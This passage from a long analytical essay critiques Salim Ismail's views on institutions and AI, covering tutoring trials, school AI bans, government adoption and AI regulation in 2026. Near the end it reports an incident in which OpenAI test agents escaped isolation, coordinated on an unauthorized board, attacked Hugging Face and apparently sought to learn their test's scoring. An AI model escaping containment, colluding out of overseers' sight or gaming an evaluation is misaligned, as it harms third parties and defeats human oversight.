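| Arizona charter school, English | 65% would be proficient after one year | 28% |
| Arizona charter school, math | 60% would be proficient after one year | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory School, Austin | 50% to 60% passed after it adopted Alpha's platform | 21% passed, up from 19% |

At the Austin school, the share of students working at grade level also fell from 10% to zero. The school was already failing when Alpha arrived, and the Arizona scores are preliminary and have no baseline, so neither case proves the software did harm. But Alpha's leaders were badly wrong about how students would do outside their private schools.

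### Trials of AI tutoring

Ismail's broader claim does not depend on Alpha, and researchers have begun to test it with studies that can separate cause from correlation. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November by the AI Hub for Education, counts 52 such papers, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

AI tutors do best under close supervision or with motivated learners. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who chatted with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors. However, human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors themselves planned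 and taught lessons for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Students gained about as much as they did from human tutors, to within a quarter of a standard deviation. But people studying for the GRE are usually motivated to learn.

Gains are harder to achieve in ordinary classrooms. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used the practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial math sessions. Assignment to the program raised their scores by 1.3 percentile ranks per term, about as much as Khan Academy achieves without AI. Most students hardly used the tutor, and the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

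College students fared worse in a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates, which Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Students with access also participated much less in their courses' online systems.

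These trials support Ismail's view of teachers more strongly than his view of lessons. When students ignore a tutor or let it replace their own work, somebody has to get them to engage, which is the coaching he wants teachers to do.

### New York City changes its mind

In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's public schools blocked it on their devices and networks. In May the chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban and said the initial fear had overlooked the technology's potential. In September 2026 the city imposed a one-year pause on generative AI use by students through eighth grade. The pause covers about 600,000 children, or two thirds of enrollment.

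*NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that high school students may still use AI in limited ways, for topics such as career readiness. The city exempted assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English, and it barred teachers from grading with AI. *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (Chalkbeat, 2026) notes that days before classes began, the city still hadn't said which tools the ban covered. Los Angeles has also restricted students' use of AI, and *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) describes a growing national movement.

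Ismail might call both New York bans immune responses, but they were not slow. The country's largest school system adopted a policy, dropped it and then adopted another in under four years. The second ban also had better evidence to support it. Khanmigo added little to ordinary practice software in Tennessee, so New York's middle schoolers should lose very little from a year without such a tutor if they keep the software. They would lose more if AI tutors improved a lot during the pause.

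Banning AI at school does less to limit its use for homework. RAND found that 54% of US students used AI for school in 2025, up more than 15 percentage points in a year or two. In *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller describe a study of about 27,000 Chinese high school students in which those who used AI got better homework results but did much worse on exams. The losses were concentrated among about 80% of the students, so a minority seem to have used it well.

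### The case for public vetoes

A shopper who dislikes one of Procter & Gamble's detergents can buy another brand, but a child at a public school usually has to stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization and complaining to it. People who can't leave depend on somebody being obliged to answer their complaints. Unions, courts and public consultation create that obligation, and they would be much weaker if they could never stop anything.

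Alpha's attempts to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, show how vetoes can block a new kind of school. By spring 2026 it had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved. The Texas Tribune found that officials doubted two hours was enough and asked whether a model tried mostly on affluent children would suit those who were behind. Some objected that Alpha's co-founder, MacKenzie Price, and her husband would help oversee a charter school that paid their companies. In Utah, Alpha's leaders admitted they had not checked the state's curriculum standards. "Unfortunately, change is hard," Price wrote afterward, an explanation Ismail might also have given. But the Arizona scores make the refusals look sensible, and Ismail cannot blame the teachers' unions for the Texas refusal, because a largely conservative state board made that decision.

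Alpha then found its own version of the edge in Texas, which had created vouchers that put public money toward private school tuition. The office in charge checked only that a school was in Texas, was accredited, had operated for two years and gave annual standardized tests. Most of Alpha's more than 30 Texas campuses were approved. Parents choose these schools and can leave them, which weakens the case for vetoing the schools on their behalf, though taxpayers still have an interest in whether the schools work.

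Vetoes also have drawbacks. Medellín waited about two decades for its tunnel. Limits on Uber protected passengers, but also taxi owners, who had money at stake. But the same institutions can remove obstacles. Ismail complained in 2016 that the financial sector was attacking bitcoin. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that regulators had acted arbitrarily in rejecting a bitcoin fund, and within five months they approved several, including one from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

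Ismail has offered two remedies for institutional resistance. In Toronto he said civilization would survive only if people "suppress the immune systems". A month earlier in Manila, he had made a more careful proposal. Ignacio's *Big businesses must be ready to 'radically change' to survive* reports that Ismail described the immune response as a security measure that rightly treats most new things as threats, and proposed training it to work faster. Arizona came close to doing that with Alpha. It approved one school, and a year of exam results gave other states better evidence than Alpha's projections, although the school's students bore the risk.

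## Governments and AI in 2026

*The Organizational Singularity*, in its chapter on governments as users of AI, is less critical of public vetoes than Ismail's 2016 talk in Toronto. Ismail accepts that public bodies have good reasons to be defensive, since they answer to taxpayers and have to follow the law. "The immune system isn't a bug," he writes. "It's the product." He still calls this defensiveness a death sentence, because he expects agencies that can't match the speed of private companies to fail the people they serve.

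Ismail lists five ways in which governments differ from firms. The most important is that their antibodies are law, such as civil service protections, union agreements and procurement rules. Citizens also can't switch to another provider. Regulatory compliance limits what a company can do, but it is much of an agency's work. Procurement rules are meant to prevent corruption rather than save time, and he puts the average federal technology purchase at more than 18 months. Even an agency of 20 people sits inside a much larger bureaucracy. He would let a company that small rebuild itself in place, but he concludes that every public body must build at the edge.

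Working at the edge of an organization protects a new unit less in government than in a company. Yahoo's leaders could have exempted Brickhouse from the furniture rule. A minister usually can't exempt a small unit from procurement or civil service law, so that part of the immune system still constrains it. Ismail partly recognizes this when he tells governments to launch a service that citizens actually use within 12 months and to reform procurement at the same time, because otherwise "the deployment dies". Where that reform needs a new law, his plan depends on the slow process that working at the edge was supposed to avoid.

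### The federal workforce cuts

The book's cautionary tale is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025. According to Ismail, it eliminated 271,000 federal positions, or 9% of the workforce, and its leaders claimed savings of more than $100 billion. He says DOGE failed because it removed people without redesigning their work.

Most of Ismail's figures are accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a net fall of 271,000 federal jobs, or 9%, between January and November 2025. More than half of that fall came from people who accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. As he says, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found no noticeable effect on the path of federal spending. He also cites an unnamed nonpartisan analysis that found a net increase in costs. The best-known estimate, from the Partnership for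 Public Service, put the costs at $135 billion. That was slightly less than DOGE claimed to have saved at the time, although reporters had found large errors in DOGE's figures.

Cato's finding, however, is little evidence for or against Ismail's explanation. The Congressional Budget Office put the pay and benefits of civilian federal employees at $271 billion in 2022. Cutting 9% of that saves roughly $25 billion a year, well under 1% of a budget of about $7 trillion, so total spending would hardly have moved even if DOGE had redesigned every workflow perfectly. Measurements of the services themselves would be better evidence, but Ismail gives none to support his claim that backlogs grew and service got worse.

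In the interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Ismail said Republican leaders once invited him to speak, and he proposed to explain how to cut the cost of government tenfold within ten years. The talk fell through when he told them they would have to embrace technology. Dismissing every civilian federal employee would save about 4% of that cost. A tenfold cut would have to come mainly from pensions, healthcare, defense and interest on the debt, which AI agents can't automate away.

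DOGE also complicates the idea that law is government's immune system. Courts blocked some of the dismissals, yet the workforce shrank by 9% in ten months. DOGE resembled an edge unit because it was a small team of outsiders with the president's backing. The episode does support the part of Ismail's advice about building a replacement, because DOGE never built one for the work it cut.

### The United Arab Emirates

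Ismail calls the United Arab Emirates the "cleanest existence proof" that a national government can follow his method. The country appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017, developed its own AI model, Falcon, and automated 108 government services. He adds that 97% of government entities have adopted AI tools and that an AI assistant handles human resources questions for more than 50,000 employees.

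The minister and the model are easy to confirm. Fortune (2023) interviewed Omar Al Olama, the first person to hold the post, and an Abu Dhabi research institute has released versions of Falcon that anyone can download. The other numbers are harder to interpret. Ismail doesn't cite a source for them, say how many services the government offers in total, or explain what counts as automated. An agency could count as an adopter if a few of its staff used a chatbot. His plan also lists the human resources assistant as a service for citizens, but that assistant serves government employees.

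Ismail wants governments to have their own models, or at least control over the ones they license, in case a foreign supplier raises prices or has to follow another country's orders. That worry is realistic, since a US order in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models out of use for 19 days. The UAE's Falcon removes only part of the risk, because advanced models run mostly on American-designed chips, and the US government controls their export.

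The UAE, Ismail's main example, is a poor guide to what democracies can do. He says the pressure to improve public services comes "from below, not above", and that a mayor who can't match private companies will lose the next election. In the UAE the pressure came from above, since Emiratis can't vote their ministers out. They elect only half of a 40-member advisory council, and most residents are foreigners who can't vote.

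Ismail acknowledges that few governments have such a small population or so much executive authority. He says other governments should copy the sequence of steps but not the institutions. But the first step is to appoint a minister or official who can override procurement rules, and in a democracy the legislature usually has to grant that power.

Estonia is a better test, since it has coalition governments and independent courts. It finished putting its public services online in December 2024, when couples could first start a divorce online. The effort took more than 20 years and mostly predated AI agents, so it shows that a democracy can rebuild its services, but not that it can do so quickly.

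The book's other examples rely on a weak measure, the share of queries a chatbot handles without passing them to a person. Ismail reports a share of 82% to 90% for Bobbi, a British police assistant, and more than half for Singapore's Ask Jamie. Those figures include queries from people who got a wrong answer or gave up. In 2021 Singapore's health ministry took Ask Jamie off its website after it gave safe-sex advice to people asking about positive Covid tests.

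### Free zones and test areas

Ismail also wants governments to try policies in a limited area and then expand the ones that work. His model is Dubai's free zones. He told Info-Tech Research Group that companies there, in fields such as media, can operate without the usual regulations. He would test stablecoins (digital currencies tied to ordinary money) the same way. He also favors a universal basic income, but has "very little confidence" that governments will adopt one unless they run out of alternatives.

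Britain has tried a more supervised version. Since 2016 its financial regulator has let firms test new products on a limited number of real customers. Economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered the program, though this doesn't show that customers also benefited.

Some approvals may not need an experiment. Ismail says getting permission for a wind turbine in Colorado used to take two years, until an applicant put the power lines and other obstacles on a digital map. The system could then approve a site in 30 seconds. Such a map can show whether a turbine would hit a power line, but it can't determine whether neighbors should have to live beside the turbine.

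Test areas work only if what is being tested stays inside. A faulty payment app harms the customers who signed up for it, but in July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems.

### What Ismail says about AI rules

In May 2026 an audience member in Toronto asked Ismail whether government policy could keep AI under control. He answered, "How freaked out do you want to be?" Digital Journal took this to mean he was not optimistic and reported no further explanation.

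Ismail co-hosts the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of Singularity University. In the episode *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon, Claude Outpaces ChatGPT, and Consulting Gets Replaced* (2026), he said of governments and AI that "they're not ready, they're not willing, they're not able". He also called for a convention like the one at Bretton Woods in 1944, where 44 countries designed the postwar monetary system. In another episode the following month (2026), he described the problem as how to govern systems that people barely understand but "can't afford not to use".

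These remarks don't fit together well. A convention needs governments that are willing and able to negotiate. The meeting at Bretton Woods lasted three weeks, but British and American officials had spent about two years preparing for it. At the rate Ismail claims, AI would double at least ten times in that period. He also has a financial interest in the diagnosis. In the March episode he said that every institution needs rebuilding and called this "the biggest advisory opportunity in the history of mankind".

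None of these statements covers whether governments should license AI models, who should test them or who should pay when they cause harm. The Moonshots episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026) covered whether AI can or should be paused, and *The Hugging Face Breach, Moonshot AI Valued at $20B* covered the July break-in. The published summaries name Ismail as a host of both but don't give his opinion.

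### Fear as a reflex

Ismail told Info-Tech Research Group that people fear AI because the amygdala makes them ten times more likely to notice bad news than good. He attributes this bias to the dangers people faced 10,000 years ago, when ignoring a noise in the bushes could be fatal but missing good news meant losing only some fruit. He would remove everyone's amygdala if he could. He also says that when people first see a self-driving car, they want to ban it until it is safe, although they put up with drunk drivers.

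He has a point about the cars. Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But the surgery would be a bad idea. A woman known as S.M., who lost her amygdala to a rare disease, feels almost no fear of outside threats. Researchers who studied her reported in 2011 that she had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

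A reflex everyone shares can't explain why attitudes toward AI differ so much between countries. In the April episode of Moonshots, the hosts said that 23% of the American public was optimistic about AI, compared with about 80% in China. One of Ismail's co-hosts thought the cause must be "something in the system". The hosts also reported that 73% of experts were optimistic, which fits Ismail's view that fear fades with familiarity. But more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, who are about as familiar with the technology as anyone, signed a letter in July 2026 seeking ways to slow it down.

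Ismail admits that he sees the future through "rose colored glasses", but he agrees with the former Google executive Mo Gawdat that the world faces about ten years of serious danger. He says that handling it badly could bring several hundred years of dark ages. He attributes the danger mainly to failing institutions and the disruption of moving from scarcity to abundance.

The July break-in is a different kind of danger because the AI agents themselves caused it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

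Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the investigation's limits. METR and another research group, Redwood, had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had no access to the model that had done most to start the attack, and OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the logs. The full story could therefore be worse or more innocent than METR's account.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was frightened by how well the agents communicated and how selflessly they behaved. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and put its largest training runs on hold while it tested new safety procedures. These responses followed a specific event with a documented cause. Ismail's theory may explain why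 people are quick to take fright, but such fears are sometimes justified, and the theory can't show that a particular danger is imaginary.

### The pacing problem

Before Ismail's first book came out, legal scholars were already using the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, edited a volume on the problem with two colleagues in 2011. Marchant argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. His remedies included laws that expire unless legislators renew them, scheduled reviews, and industry codes and standards that don't need a legislature's approval.

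The technology writer Azeem Azhar brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2021 book *Exponential*. He calls the distance between fast technologies and slowly adapting institutions the "exponential gap". He defines an exponential technology as one that improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly constant cost, for several decades. Improvement of 10% a year means doubling in a little over seven years, so Azhar's argument would hold even if Ismail's figure of eight to ten weeks for AI were many times too short.

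Marchant and Azhar can explain the gap between AI and the law without the institutional resistance that Ismail describes, because a law can become outdated when the technology it covers changes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and built it around particular uses of AI. Legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the act came into force in August 2024.

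As a remedy, Azhar wants stronger institutions, including new rules for dominant technology companies and better protection for workers, while Ismail usually wants to get around resistance. Some delay may also be justified. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators who act fast can change a technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change.

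### Nineteen days and three bills

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act on AI within days. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had come out only days earlier, according to Big Technology's *Elon Musk Sold Investors the Future*. The models became available again on July 1.

People who follow AI closely disagreed about the order, and The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026) covers the arguments on both sides. In *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*, Shapira called the official rationale "boneheaded" but welcomed the precedent as proof that governments can pause AI. The order proved only that one government could stop one company from offering two models for 19 days. Pausing development everywhere would also require China's cooperation.

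Legislation has moved much more slowly. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one, the SAFE AI Act, would take another 18 months to start. California moved faster, passing a safety law for advanced AI in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one.

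Ismail is therefore right about Congress but wrong about the executive branch. The executive could move fast only because Congress had already given it the power in a 2018 export law. Moving fast also had drawbacks. Lawfare, a legal publication, said in October that the administration had in effect created a licensing system for AI models, and as of early November officials were refusing to release information about it. Companies can't easily comply with rules they haven't seen, and voters can't judge those rules. As with the workforce cuts, the administration was much faster at stopping something than at building a replacement.

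### Slowing the technology

Ismail wants institutions to speed up, while some AI developers would rather slow AI down until institutions are ready. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, warned that AI systems able to design their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It said that slowing down would probably be good, if it were possible. Eight days later, the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models.

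Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made this appeal. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argued that earlier alarms about jobs had been wrong, since US unemployment was only 4.3%. That is a fair answer to predictions of mass unemployment, but it doesn't address whether people could control a self-improving AI. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn took the warning seriously but considered a global pause "structurally unlikely".

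On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate halt. It had 1,350 signatures by the time Forrest discussed it in *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in November. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside AI companies, and lets the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. By Ismail's figures, that is roughly one doubling period. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model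 by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that a company can't do much by slowing down alone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The objection has some force against compulsory testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would hold back the leading companies most and give their rivals time to catch up.

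Ismail is not known to have responded to the letter or to Amodei's plan. His theory doesn't suggest an obvious response, because the disrupters are asking the government for stronger defenses against their own work. He came closest to commenting in March, when a co-host of Moonshots recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would prefer AI to move more slowly. Ismail said Altman was "the guy pushing it."
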